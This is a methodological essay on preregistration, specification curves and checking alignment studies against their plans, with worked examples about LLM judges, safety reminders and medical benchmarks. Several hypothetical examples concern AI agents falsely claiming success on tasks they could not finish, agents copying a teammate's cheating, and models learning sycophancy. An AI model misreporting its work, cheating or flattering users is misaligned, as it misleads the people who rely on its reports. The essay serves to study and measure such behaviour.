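| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 points | A | Count as safe |
| 0.7 points | A | Leave out |
| 3.0 points | A | Count as unsafe |
| 3.0 points | B | Count as safe |
| 3.8 points | B | Leave out |
| 6.0 points | B | Count as unsafe |

Only the last result is significant (p = 0.045), and a researcher who reported it alone would mislead her readers. Reporting all six shows them that the conclusion depends on both choices. The median is 3.0 points, but it gives judge B the same weight as judge A even though judge B is wrong about warnings, so someone still has to decide which specifications to trust.

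The real curves in Gringras's study were more consistent for one set-up, map-reduce, in which a model splits a question into parts and answers them separately. His main curve combined three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models and two rules for handling unreadable answers. Map-reduce lowered the odds of a safe answer in all 18 resulting specifications, by 27% to 49%.

Large specification curves are hard to read. *IPMAN* (2026) shows that readers can barely match estimates to their specifications when there are 144, and that doing so is nearly impossible with 1,728. Each additional choice between two options doubles the number of specifications. The inventors of the method displayed only 250 of their own 1,728 specifications, 200 of them chosen at random, so a plan for a large multiverse should also state which results the graph will show.

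The number of significant results is a poor summary, because overlapping specifications tend to succeed or fail together. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) omits this count by design and instead reports that 198 of 200 estimates were negative, with a median of −0.533 and a range from −1.513 to +0.097.

A researcher can test the whole set at once by randomly reassigning the labels "reminder" and "no reminder" to the answers, rerunning all the specifications and recording the median effect. After a thousand repetitions, she counts how often chance produced a median as large as the real one. *Specification analysis for technology use and teenager well-being* (2022) objects to formal tests of the median effect and values the curve mainly as a description. A significant median also doesn't show that the answers became safer, since a biased judge could produce one.

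### Who chose the specifications

The researcher who lists the specifications may already know which ones worked. Van den Akker and colleagues note that a researcher can cherry-pick the range of analyses just as she can cherry-pick one. Suppose the reminder has no effect, and a researcher who has seen the results of 24 independent specifications includes only the 12 most favourable in her multiverse. On average, the median of those 12 will show a fall of about 1.9 points. That is much smaller than the 5.5 points she would get by reporting only the best specification, but the true effect is zero.

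The choice of specifications can reverse a conclusion. Gringras also tested a set-up in which a second call to the model criticises the first answer. In his main analysis, this lowered measured safety by 0.8 points. But in a broader exploratory curve, which varied nine choices across five models, 74.2% of specifications showed a significant improvement.

Vaccaro replies that researchers can preregister the multiverse itself, including the models, prompts and settings, along with the rule for combining the results. This prevents researchers from dropping inconvenient specifications after running them, provided they register the set they actually run. Gringras registered a list of 29 choices that could affect the result, but his main curve varied only three, and the choices he implemented don't match the list one to one.

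Registering a list of specifications can't remove a bias that was already in it. A researcher who knew the results should take the list from a source that didn't depend on them. She could include every judge and exclusion rule used in published papers on the benchmark, or ask an outsider to write the list. In either case, she should add the least favourable specification she knows of.

An AI agent could also propose specifications. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents produced 4,392 of them for a question about immigration and support for welfare, far more than one analyst would think of. But agents with opposing opinions favoured different choices, so the instructions should not reveal which result the team wants.

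The rule for summarising the results matters as much as the list of specifications. Vaccaro suggests a specification curve, a worst-case summary, or a statistical model that pools the results. The worst-case summary is the hardest to manipulate. If the researcher may claim an effect only when every specification shows one, adding favourable specifications doesn't help her, and she would have to leave out every unfavourable one. But a single bad judge can hide a real effect.

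### Stricter thresholds

A researcher who wants to report one specification can instead use a stricter significance threshold. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of analyses she could have reported. With 24 specifications, p has to be below 0.05 / 24, or about 0.002. In the example with 800 requests, the difference then has to reach 8.7 points instead of 5.5. If the reminder does nothing, the chance that any of the 24 results passes is at most 5%, so the correction is valid even if she has seen all of them and registers the best.

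The correction cuts her power to detect a real fall of 7.9 points from 80% at the usual threshold to about 39%. Getting back to 80% would take nearly 1,570 requests, and she can't add requests to a finished archive. The correction is also stricter than necessary when specifications overlap. To allow for the overlap, she can shuffle the labels as before, record the smallest of the 24 p-values from each shuffle, and set her threshold at the value that only 5% of those minimums fall below.

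The correction covers only the analyses the researcher counts. If she chose from 100 independent specifications but counted 24, her chance of a false positive is about 19%. The count should include the prompts she abandoned, the topics she skimmed and the models she left out. She should settle it before seeing the p-value, because a result with p = 0.0015 stays significant only if she counts 33 or fewer analyses, which gives her a reason to leave some out.

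A stricter threshold doesn't correct the size of the estimate either. If the reminder really lowers unsafe answers by four points, any result that reaches 8.7 points is more than twice the true effect.

### A vague plan and a complete one

Suppose a public archive contains 6,240 transcripts from six AI models. Each model attempted 520 office tasks twice, once with an instruction to report problems openly and once without. Every task included a broken tool, so no model could finish any of them, and any claim of success is false. The paper that announced the archive reports false claims in 30% of transcripts but doesn't compare the two prompts. A team wants to know whether the instruction reduces false claims.

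| Field | Vague plan | Complete plan | What the vague plan leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | The instruction makes agents more honest | In these six models, on tasks with a broken tool, the instruction lowers the share of transcripts that claim success | What counts as honesty, and for which agents |
| Prior exposure | We have not analysed the data | We downloaded the archive on 3 October. We all know the 30% figure and have read 42 transcripts from 20 tasks. Nobody has opened the original labels or compared the prompts. We have filed no other plan | What the team has seen |
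| Models | Leading models | All six, identified by the version stored in each file | Which models to report |
| Items | The public transcripts | Release 1.2, without the 20 tasks we have read from, leaving 500 tasks and 6,000 transcripts | Which release and which tasks |
| Prompts and settings | As in the original study | Both system prompts and all settings, copied in full. If a stored prompt or model version is missing or wrong, we drop that model's pair of transcripts for the task | What to do with mislabelled files |
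| Judge | An LLM judge | Gemini 3 Flash at temperature 0, with the attached prompt. It does not see the system prompt | The judge, its prompt and what it can see |
| Unclear cases | Handled appropriately | The judge answers "claims success", "admits failure" or "unclear". Unclear counts as no claim. After three failed calls, we record "unclear" | How to count them |
| Exclusions | Invalid transcripts | None for content or length. Cut-off transcripts stay in | What "invalid" means |
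| Primary measure | Dishonesty rate | Share claiming success without the instruction minus share with it, averaged over models within each task, then over tasks | The metric and how to average it |
| Smallest effect that matters | A meaningful reduction | 5 points, since a smaller gain would not justify the extra false alarms we expect | Whether a small reduction is a success |
| Test | Appropriate statistics | A 99.5% confidence interval from the 500 task averages | The test and its threshold |
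| Other specifications | Robustness checks | All eight combinations of two judges (the second is Claude Opus 4.6), unclear cases as no claim or as a claim, and cut-off transcripts in or out. We print all eight. If any has the opposite sign, we report that the conclusion depends on scoring | Which checks to run and report |
| Premise | None | If the judge finds false claims in under 10% of transcripts without the instruction, the result is "premise not met" | What to conclude if agents rarely lie |

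The team uses a 99.5% interval to account for the eight specifications. Dividing 0.05 by 8 gives 0.00625, which the team rounds down to 0.005. If the answers are independent, the interval will extend about 3.3 points either side of the estimate. The complete plan ends with how the team will interpret every possible interval, while the vague plan has only "we expect a reduction".

| Confidence interval for the reduction | Registered reading |
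| --- | --- |
| Entirely above 5 points | The instruction reduces false claims by enough to matter |
| Includes 5 but not zero | It reduces them, but perhaps not by enough |
| Includes both zero and 5 | The data cannot settle the question |
| Entirely below 5 points | Any reduction is too small to matter |

The vague plan, which would pass for a preregistration in many papers, doesn't specify the models, the tasks, the judge, the exclusions, the measure, the test, or how to treat mislabelled files and unclear cases. Even if each of these eight choices had only two options, the team could run any of 256 specifications without departing from its plan.

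A team can check its plan for gaps before registering it. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) gave AI analysts the written method of one team from the red-card study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The analysts' estimates clustered around the team's own, and the remaining variation came from choices the written method didn't cover. The team with the transcripts could give its plan and a file of shuffled scores to several fresh agents and tell them to follow the plan exactly. If the agents return different numbers, the team should find out which choice they made differently and specify it in the plan.

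## Checking a finished study against its plan

Suppose the team with the 6,240 office transcripts has registered its complete plan, run the analysis and written a paper. A reviewer should read the plan before the results, because once she knows the results, even a vague plan will look like a prediction of them. She can then work through six checks in order.

| Check | Where to look | Bad sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
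| Did someone independent date the plan? | The registry's own page | The only date comes from the authors' records |
| What had the authors and their AI tools seen by then? | The exposure statement, pilot reports, and dates stored with the outputs | Scores older than the plan, with no explanation |
| How much did the plan leave open? | The plan | Two people could follow it and get different numbers |
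| Does every registered analysis appear? | The plan's hypotheses, against the paper and its appendices | A hypothesis has vanished |
| What is the result exactly as registered? | The data and code | The paper uses another unit, metric, exclusion rule or test |
| Do the authors disclose and explain deviations? | A dated list of changes | "We followed our preregistration", with no list |

The order of the checks matters because failing an early one weakens all the later ones. If the authors wrote the plan after seeing the results, following it exactly proves nothing. A vague plan makes the later checks too easy to pass, since hardly anything could count as a deviation. A study that discloses six deviations from a complete plan may well be better evidence than a study with no deviations from a vague one.

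The reviewer should compare the plan and the paper in both directions. She looks for each hypothesis from the plan in the paper, to check that every registered analysis appears, and then looks for each claim from the abstract in the plan. The second comparison catches exploratory findings presented as registered ones.

She should ask for the result exactly as registered, even if the authors' change was an improvement. Suppose the office team counted "unclear" verdicts as no claim of success, as its plan required, and found a reduction of 4.1 points, with an interval from 0.8 to 7.4. Under the plan, this means the instruction helps, but perhaps not by enough. Because the judge had called many transcripts unclear, the team then left those out and found a reduction of 8.7 points, with an interval from 5.3 to 12.1, which would be enough to matter. Leaving them out may be defensible, but readers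 need both numbers to see that the conclusion depends on that choice.

A reader can use the date and reason for each deviation to judge how much it matters. If a company retires the judge model, the team has to change its plan whatever the results look like. An optional change that the team made after seeing the results deserves much more suspicion, because the team might not have made it if it had weakened the finding.

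### What a timestamp and a hash prove

A registry has no stake in a study's result, so its timestamp is credible evidence that the plan existed by a certain date. The timestamp doesn't show what the researchers had already seen by then, or whether they registered other plans and kept them private.

A file hash is a short code that changes with any edit to the file. If the authors print the hash of their plan and later release the plan, a reader can recompute the hash and confirm that this is the file they hashed. But the hash contains no date, so authors can write a plan after the study, hash it and print the hash. They can also hash ten plans and release the one that fits their results.

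Authors have to give the plan or its hash to somebody else before they run the study to show when they wrote it. Posting only the hash on a public registry keeps the plan confidential and lets readers check later that the wording hasn't changed. The project's own version history isn't enough, because Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, lets users set the date of a change and lets a repository's owner rewrite its history. The public repository that Blandfort and Pawar used for their plan has this weakness, and a private repository is even weaker evidence because outsiders can't watch it.

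A hash also can't show that the authors followed their plan. But if they publish the script and the saved outputs, a reviewer can run the hashed script and check whether it returns the numbers in the paper.

### Registering after the results are known

Medical registers record when each trial started and finished, so outsiders can spot late registration. Mathieu and colleagues (2009) checked 323 trials in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, which Baldwin and colleagues cite, and found that 45 (13.9%) were registered after completion. Papers on language models seldom give the dates of their runs, so a reviewer often has to look for other signs of late registration.

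Mismatched dates are the clearest sign that a plan contains a false statement or was edited later. Saved model responses often have timestamps, and the judge's labels may too. If a team stated in a plan registered on 3 October that nobody had run the judge, but the judge's labels date from 1 October, the statement was false. If a plan includes a model version released after the plan's supposed date, someone must have edited the plan after that date.

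A plan can also contain details that the authors could hardly have known in advance. It might give the exact number of responses left after exclusions, or have a rule for a rare formatting error found in only one model's answers. It might set the smallest effect that matters at 3.9 points when the study found 4.0. Each of these can have an innocent explanation, such as a pilot run, so the reviewer should ask the authors before drawing conclusions.

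Confirming every hypothesis in the plan is weak evidence of the same problem. If each of 12 independent hypotheses had an 80% chance of being confirmed, all 12 would be confirmed only about 7% of the time. But hypotheses in one paper are rarely independent, and some are almost certain to be confirmed.

None of these signs would expose a careful researcher who reads the results, writes a plausible plan and waits a week before claiming to start the study. A reviewer can catch clumsy late registration, but when the data are public she mostly has to trust the authors' account of what they had seen before registering.

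### How often researchers keep to their plans

In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen and colleagues (2021) checked the articles that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017 against their plans. Of the 27 preregistered studies, only two followed their plans completely, and only one disclosed all its departures. The researchers were early adopters who had volunteered for the badge, so carelessness about research standards probably doesn't explain the results. Many may not have known how specific a plan should be, or that they should report small changes.

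Medicine has had more practice with preregistration, but its record is also poor. The COMPare project checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered outcomes. On average, a trial report included 58.2% of the specified outcomes and about five undeclared new ones. Mathieu and colleagues found discrepancies in the main outcome in 46 of the 147 trials that investigators had registered properly and in time. They could assess the effect of the change in 23 of these 46 trials, and in 19 of those 23 it favoured a statistically significant result.

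*Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (TARG Meta-Research Group, 2023), a systematic review that combined many such checks, estimated that between 29% and 37% of registered studies had at least one undisclosed discrepancy in a primary outcome. Nearly all the evidence came from clinical trials, so the figure can't be applied to alignment research. But alignment preprints usually lack the public registers, legal requirements and editors who know what to look for that clinical trials have, so it would be surprising if they did better by default.

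A discrepancy doesn't necessarily make a finding wrong. Researchers often have good reasons to change a plan, and some of these checks count even a minor change to the sample size as a deviation. Failing to disclose a change is more worrying, because a reader who sees a badge or a registration link will probably assume that someone has checked the study against its plan.

### A hypothesis tested on a different unit

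*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), a medical benchmark, is an example of how informative a disclosed deviation can be. Gringras gave six models 60 scenarios, ten times each, and scored each response from 0 to 4 for "omission harm", meaning how much necessary information it left out. He registered eight hypotheses on OSF before the main run. The first was that each model's median omission harm would be above 0.5.

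In the main analysis, all six models pass this test, with every p-value below 0.0001. But the registered test used scenarios as the unit of analysis and left out empty responses, while the main analysis used individual responses and gave empty ones the worst possible score, 4. Under the registered rules, five models pass and GPT-5.2 does not (p = 0.08).

The main analysis of GPT-5.2 used 125 scores from 53 scenarios. Some scenarios contributed five responses each, and responses to the same scenario are not independent evidence. Eighteen of the 125 responses were empty. Scoring an empty response as harmful is defensible, since a patient who gets no answer gets no help, but 85 of the 86 empty responses in the main run had used the full allowance of 2,048 tokens, so a higher limit might have produced answers.

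How empty responses are handled matters even more for the second hypothesis, that models withhold more from patients than from doctors who ask the same question. GPT-5.2 appears to treat patients 0.52 points better than doctors when empty responses are counted, but 0.41 points worse when they are excluded, as registered. Four of the other five models show a significant gap in separate tests, but only three do after the registered correction for multiple tests. The overall finding still holds, since the average gap across those five models was 0.38 points (p = 0.003).

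The disclosures also show that 540 of the 785 scores in the main evaluation came from a pilot run, which departed from the plan. Gringras had already used pilot results to choose scenarios, dropping those that caused trouble for only one model. The finding that models generally leave out important information is therefore less surprising than a p-value below 0.0001 suggests.

The plan also called for comparing doctors' scores with the detailed evaluation behind the main results, which used Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody ran this check as registered. Two doctors scored 100 responses, but they used the rubric of a simpler LLM judge, so their agreement supports that judge rather than the detailed evaluation. Only seven of these responses also had a detailed score. Their average was 1.43 in the detailed evaluation, but 0.14 and 0.00 from the two doctors. The sample is very small, and the doctors' rubric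 capped the score at 1 if a response offered any practical way forward, but the gap is large enough that the registered check would have been worth running.

An earlier version of the paper had a table comparing the plan with the analysis. For the first hypothesis, it listed the test as "identical" and the deviations as "none". The revised version corrected this; otherwise, most readers would never have learned about the change of unit. A table of deviations is useful, but a reviewer should still compare a few rows with the registration.

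### Frozen in private, by researchers who knew the pattern

In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) studied automated searches for better prompts and settings around fixed models, including a small one tuned on data about ageing. They wrote a plan for each of their four studies. The first three plans have hashes, but the freeze times appear only in their private repository. They point out that a reader can use the hash to check which file they froze, but not when they froze it.

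These three plans therefore fail the first check, though the disclosures help a reader judge how much that matters. In the second study, prompts found by search raised a larger model's accuracy by 34 points, but only to about what it would score by always giving the most common answer. The third study tested whether the same thing would happen elsewhere, and Xu and Chen state that they were "not blind to the pattern" when they planned it.

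Knowing the pattern could have led the researchers to choose tests that would reproduce it. But the pattern did not recur in the third study's four confirmatory tests, where the searched prompts beat the most common answer by 14 to 20 points. It did seem to recur on a set of forecasting questions, but that set had 977 test questions and the plan required 1,000, so the researchers reported the result as exploratory. Someone who secretly wrote the plan afterwards would have had little reason to include a rule that excluded the most supportive result. This doesn't replace an independent timestamp, but it makes their account more believable.

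Other disclosures help readers interpret the number of successes. In the first study, a pilot had already shown the likely direction of two hypotheses. In the third, a simple baseline was not meaningfully worse than the searched prompts in seven of 12 tests. In four of those seven, the search started from the baseline and returned it unchanged, so the difference was exactly zero. Xu and Chen mark these four tests as trivial.

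They also found a mismatch between the plan and the code they had frozen with it. The plan defined a warning for searches that accepted no new candidate, but the code issued it whenever the final choice was the starting point. The code flagged four of the 16 searches, although none met the plan's definition. No conclusion depended on the warning, but the mismatch shows why a reviewer should read the code against the plan even if both hashes are correct.

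Xu and Chen registered the fourth study, which has the best timestamp, on OSF on 3 November 2026, before calling any model on the replication or test data. They promised in their plan to record hashes of all the request texts before the replication stage, but they recorded them as each evaluation ran. They had mentioned this in an addendum and did not consider it a deviation. After the results were in, OpenAI's coding agent Codex concluded in a review that it was one. Under their own rule, any deviation made every result descriptive, including the five claims, out of 12, that had met their criteria. They reran the analysis with the new labels, and all 8,426 numbers stayed the same.

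The missing hashes make it harder to prove that the researchers fixed the requests in advance, but the estimates are unaffected. A reader could reasonably give these results more weight than the label "descriptive" suggests. The rule was badly designed because it gave researchers a strong reason not to record trivial deviations. Researchers should specify in the plan which kinds of deviation would affect which claims.

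### Runs older than the plan

In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) reused saved predictions, as many alignment studies do, from programs that find relations between people, places and other things in documents. The researchers kept the predictions fixed and changed how they were scored. In one comparison, one system's clear lead over another (+0.031) became a near tie (−0.005) when the researchers switched to a revised answer key.

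Lu and colleagues froze their plan on 3 October 2026, and say this locked the analysis but not the data. The first of their three confirmatory comparisons reused old predictions, and the third included training runs from 17 to 19 September. They call these tests "confirmatory in discipline rather than prospectively registered", which accurately describes most preregistered work on saved outputs.

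In the third comparison, the registered statistic was negative for 13 of 15 random seeds, which are different random starting points. The significant result (p = 0.011) came from a different statistic, an average over three training runs, and it was positive. The three values were 0.031, 0.031 and −0.017, all from the September runs that predate the plan. A reader who saw only the p-value and the word "registered" would not have known about the change of statistic or the earlier data. Lu and colleagues report the comparison as preliminary and show that the other two remain significant without it.

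The paper also reports predictions that failed. For example, the researchers predicted that fewer than 80% of the seeds would agree on the sign, but 87% did. The paper claims that its new way of combining scores matches the best single scoring method to within 0.10, and discloses that the researchers chose this margin after the freeze. At a margin of 0.05, the claim passes with one standard method of calculating the interval and fails with another. The paper labels the 0.10 margin as exploratory, so readers know to treat the equivalence claim with caution.

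The plan has 147 dated amendments. That many changes would be more alarming if they weren't public, but few reviewers will read them all. Reviewers can save time by starting with the amendments that affect the confirmatory comparisons and checking which of those came after the relevant results.

### What rerunning the prompts can show

If a reviewer sends a study's saved prompts to the same model again, different answers would prove little about the study, because the model may be inconsistent. Zhu and Zhang (2026) ran into this problem in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*. They wanted to study whether a model can predict from a partial solution if the final answer will be right, and they first registered minimum standards for the model's consistency. The model failed to meet those standards in two separate campaigns, so they never reached their main question.

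In one campaign, researchers requested the same rankings twice within a short period. The typical correlation between the two sets was 0.40, but the plan required 0.90. In the other, they repeated byte-for-byte identical requests the next day and got an agreement of 0.78, but the plan required 0.99. The provider returned the same information about the model both times. Agreement was about the same for requests repeated on the same day (0.805) as for those repeated on different days (0.800). Four providers had similar problems.

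Shared servers probably cause part of this, because they process many customers' requests together and the size of the batch can slightly alter the calculations, even at temperature 0. Zhu and Zhang also ran a model on their own server with software designed to prevent this effect. The software helped under light use, but heavy use raised the disagreement more than eightfold.

The judge in the second campaign had the unusually demanding task of ranking ten candidates, some of them almost tied, so a tiny change could alter the whole ranking. Simple labels are more stable. In Gringras's earlier study of agent set-ups, 98.3% of the judge's labels stayed the same on a second run.

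A study's conclusions may hold even when individual outputs change. Xu and Chen reran one model on a different graphics chip, and about 58% of its answers on the test data differed in at least one token. Accuracy changed by at most one percentage point in any configuration, and all nine conclusions they recalculated stayed the same.

A reviewer should therefore run two checks. First, she should run the registered script on the archived outputs, which should reproduce the published numbers almost exactly. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the script, the data or the paper. Second, she should generate new outputs from the same prompts and check that they give a similar estimate. She can calculate how much difference to expect. Suppose the office team's judge scores 3,000 transcripts per condition again and changes 1.7% of its labels at random, with changes equally likely in either direction.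 The estimated reduction should move by less than about 0.7 percentage points in 95% of reruns. A change of three points would need an explanation, such as an update to the judge model.

When a model's outputs vary between runs, authors can run the registered prompts several times and keep the most favourable run, and every setting will still match the plan. The plan should therefore fix the number of runs, and the authors should publish a log of all calls, including failed ones. If the archived outputs are missing, nobody can recreate them later to check whether the authors chose among runs.

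Reviewers should judge whether a study followed its plan separately from whether the plan was good. Zhu and Zhang followed their plan strictly and did not lower its two thresholds when the model failed. But the plan was poor because they set the thresholds without knowing how noisy the judge was. They estimate that a pilot with about 2% of the study's calls would have shown that neither threshold was achievable.

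### Several registrations in a row

Xu and Chen wrote each of their later plans knowing the earlier results, and a longer series raises the same problem. Suppose a researcher registers ten experiments on whether AI agents copy each other's cheating, and in the first, most agents cheat after seeing a teammate get away with it. Each experiment produces new behaviour to measure, so its plan can be written before its data exist, unlike the plan for a reanalysis of saved predictions.

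A reader can't tell from the number of registrations what the researcher knew when she wrote each plan. If she registers ten experiments together before running any, no plan can depend on another experiment's results, whereas if she registers and runs them one at a time, the tenth plan can draw on nine sets of results. Working one at a time is normal and sensible, but it changes what a success means. Repeating a strong effect with the same models and a slightly different task is useful as a replication, though the researcher can be fairly sure of the outcome beforehand.

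An experiment with a new question is a more demanding test, even if it comes late in the series. Suppose the tenth experiment puts the agents into a large network and measures how many end up cheating. Researchers who know that an agent copies one teammate can predict that cheating will probably spread, but not how far.

For a series like this, the reviewer should make a table with one row per experiment, listing the registration date, the dates of the runs, and the earlier results and pilots that bear on the prediction. The table would show which of the ten predictions were risky when the author made them. The reviewer should also search the registry for related experiments that the author registered but never reported.

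## Whether preregistration makes results more trustworthy

Preregistering a study takes time, and so does checking whether the researchers kept to their plan. Researchers disagree about whether preregistration makes results more trustworthy. Some think it matters whether a hypothesis came before the results, while others think only the evidence and the reasoning matter. Studies that compare preregistered papers with ordinary ones haven't resolved the disagreement, and they provide little evidence about preregistration when researchers have already seen the data.

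### Timing and severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks timing matters only as a clue to how severely a study tested its claim. A claim passes a severe test if it fits the data and would very probably have fitted them less well had it been false. Mayo (2026) writes in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* that the severity in a properly designed significance test is 1 − *p*, so a p-value of 0.02 gives a severity of 0.98. If the researcher would have reported any of several results, the real chance of being misled is higher than *p* and the severity is lower.

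Lakens (2019) bases his case for preregistration on the idea that successful predictions are more valuable than explanations made up afterwards. He argues that preregistration lets readers judge how severe a test was, which is useful only if they accept this idea.

Searching the data isn't always harmful on Mayo's account. One of her examples is a search for a criminal in a DNA database. Suppose the database contains a million people and the test wrongly matches one innocent person in a billion. The chance of any false match is about 0.1%, so a match is strong evidence even though nobody named a suspect beforehand. If the test wrongly matched one person in 10,000, the same search would produce about 100 false matches. Mayo also once worked out what kind of car had dented hers by looking for a tail fin that fitted the dent. The dent could confirm the answer it had suggested because hardly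 any other shape could have made it.

Some findings about AI models are trustworthy without preregistration. If a base model writes out dozens of benchmark questions word for word, we can conclude that it saw them in training. Preregistration is more useful for a result like a two-point gap between two safety scores, because chance often produces gaps of that size.

*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (Devezer, Navarro and colleagues, 2021) similarly objects to the popular rule that researchers must never use the same data twice. Whether reuse does harm depends on the procedure, and a statistician who knows the procedure can correct for it. Suppose a researcher planned from the start to test whichever of two independent benchmarks showed the larger gap, and gets *p* = 0.03. The corrected value is 1 − 0.97², or about 0.06. Gunsilius and colleagues made a comparable correction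 for AI agents by replaying them. Nobody can do the same for a human researcher who has already seen the scores, for the reason Gelman and Loken gave.

Some statisticians don't think error rates matter once the data are in. Under the likelihood principle, the evidence depends only on how probable the observed data are under each hypothesis, not on whether the researcher thought of the hypothesis first or whether she kept collecting responses until the result looked good. But if she tests after each of five equal batches and stops as soon as *p* falls below 0.05, she will get a false positive about 14% of the time when there is no real effect. Mayo sees a tension between calling for preregistration and using methods that ignore such error rates. The statistician Richard Royall, whom she quotes, thinks error rates matter for planning a study but not for interpreting it.

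### Popper's other meaning of severity

Supporters of preregistration often appeal to Karl Popper, who also wanted severe tests. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, points out that Popper meant something different from Mayo. His measure can be written as

severity = P(*e* | *h*, *b*) / P(*e* | *b*),

where *e* is the evidence, *h* the hypothesis and *b* the background knowledge. A result counts for a lot if the hypothesis makes it likely and people would otherwise not have expected it. Nothing in the formula depends on when the researcher thought of the hypothesis or how many other analyses she tried.

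Popper added that a test should be "sincere", meaning that the result should have a probability well below one half given the background knowledge, and that an accepted rival theory should predict a different result. Other scientists can check both conditions by reading the published argument. Rubin concludes that even a hypothesis secretly made up to fit the results can pass a severe test in Popper's sense.

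Mayo and Rubin also count errors differently. Suppose a researcher registers three tests at the 5% level and reports only the one that came out significant. For Mayo, the relevant error rate is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, because the researcher had three chances to get a significant result. Rubin would keep it at 5%, because the researcher is making a claim about one null hypothesis and the other two tests have no logical bearing on it.

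If 1,000 researchers each ran three independent tests of effects that don't exist and published one significant result whenever they had one, they would produce about 143 false findings. They would produce about 50 if each ran a single test. Someone deciding how much to trust a published literature therefore needs to know about the unreported tests, even if those tests are logically irrelevant to each paper's claim.

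Mayo objects that Popper's approach leaves people to judge a cherry-picked claim by whether it seems believable, which lets their prejudices back in. Rubin replies that scientists make this judgement collectively, and that researchers with different biases will criticise one another. That works well when a claim attracts critics, but many papers on AI models probably get few readers willing to go through the analysis.

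### A theory that fits scores already published

Suppose a researcher has a theory that AI models learn sycophancy because human raters reward answers they agree with. Companies train models on such ratings after training them on ordinary text, so the theory implies that models should be more sycophantic after the rating stage than before it. If models instead learn sycophancy from the ordinary text, as a rival theory holds, the rating stage should make no consistent difference. Before the researcher worked out her prediction, she already knew that published scores from before and after the rating stage showed sycophancy rising in nine of ten model families.

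If rises and falls were equally likely, the probability that at least nine of the ten families show a rise would be about 1.1%. If her theory is right and each family has a 90% chance of showing a rise, that probability is about 74%. Popper's ratio is about 69, and the rival theory predicts something else, so the test looks both severe and sincere. Anyone can check this reasoning without knowing when she had the idea.

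However, the ratio of 69 depends on what counts as background knowledge. The scores were already public, and if *b* includes them, the result was certain, so P(*e* | *b*) is 1 and the ratio can't be higher than 1. To get 69, we have to imagine what people would have expected before the scores came out. Rubin acknowledges that people can reconstruct the historical situation differently and reach different conclusions.

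Mayo's approach is to ask what the researcher would have written if the scores had been different. If sycophancy had fallen in nine families, the researcher might have argued that raters dislike obvious flattery. Counting that result as well doubles the chance of a striking pattern to about 2.1%, which is still small. But if the researcher could also have chosen among five benchmarks and two definitions of "before", there would be ten versions of the test, and the chance that at least one shows a striking pattern would be about 20%, assuming the versions are independent.

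A better theory would limit how the researcher could explain her results. If the theory of flattery clearly ruled out a fall, she could not have offered the second explanation. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, discussing work by Szollosi, Donkin and colleagues, suggests that preregistration may be less necessary for strong theories because they are hard to vary. It also warns that "a weak theory, transparently tested, is still a weak theory". The theory in this example is only moderately strong, because it doesn't specify which benchmark to use.

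In a comment quoted in *the value or lack of value of preregistration in the absence of scientific theory* (2020), the psychologist Greg Francis asks what the point of preregistration is if no theory predicts the outcome. One answer is that people sometimes need to know whether something works before anyone can explain it. A company deciding whether to add a safety reminder to its system prompt wants a reliable estimate of the effect, and a preregistered plan can help provide one even without a theory of how reminders affect the model.

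The researcher might also cite an old paper that predicted the rise before the scores existed, to make up for stating her own hypothesis afterward. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) discusses this practice, known as retrieving hypotheses after the results are known. If one old paper predicted a rise and another predicted a fall, she can cite whichever turned out to be right. Whoever made the correct prediction deserves credit for taking a risk, but the old paper's date doesn't show that she would have tested that prediction on that benchmark if the scores had gone the other way.

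Her argument can show that the prediction follows from the theory, which is valuable whatever she knew. But readers can't learn from it what other results she would have accepted, so they shouldn't take the 1.1% at face value. Preregistering the test now wouldn't change that. She would do better to derive another prediction from the theory, for example that sycophancy increases with the length of the rating stage, and preregister it for models whose scores she hasn't seen.

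Rubin also argues that if researchers may depart from their plan whenever the data seem to justify it, the error rate of the whole procedure is unknown, much as it would be without a plan. This argument applies to Mayo's account as well. Rubin takes an example from Mayo and the statistician David Cox, in which a researcher plans to fit a straight line to two variables, then switches to their logarithms. If she switched because the logarithms fitted better, Mayo and Cox would make no correction, but if she switched because the result became more significant, they would. When both are true, a reader has to guess why she switched to decide whether a correction is needed.

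Rubin is right that a preregistered plan can't guarantee a 5% error rate if it lets a researcher change her analysis, for example by switching to logarithms. But readers are still better off with the plan, because they can see that she switched and compare the two results. She could also have registered a rule for when to use logarithms.

### Registered papers compared with ordinary ones

If preregistration discourages p-hacking, preregistered papers should report more null results and smaller effects. Pick, Takola and colleagues, in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, review studies that looked for these differences. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) and Allen and Mehler (2019) compared registered reports with ordinary articles. Toth and colleagues (2021) and Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) pooled registered reports with plain preregistrations. Van den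 Akker and colleagues (2024) studied only plain preregistrations.

| Study | Registered papers included | Measure | Registered | Ordinary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports | Positive results | 44% | 96% |
| Allen and Mehler | Registered reports | Positive results | 49.5% | 80–95% |
| Toth and colleagues | Both kinds | Significant results | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both kinds | Median effect size | 0.16 | 0.36 |
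| Van den Akker and colleagues | Plain preregistrations | Effect size | 0.29 | 0.36 |

The 96% figure is very hard to explain without selective reporting. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies with 90% power would succeed only 90% of the time. With the same power, we would expect a 44% success rate if about 46% of the hypotheses were true, which seems much more realistic.

The results for plain preregistration are weaker. Van den Akker and colleagues found that preregistered and ordinary studies had nearly the same share of positive results. The preregistered studies had a somewhat smaller average effect, but Pick and colleagues read the study as finding no evidence that preregistration reduced p-hacking or HARKing. Vaccaro cites it as early evidence that the reforms are working, but the figures fit Pick and colleagues' reading better.

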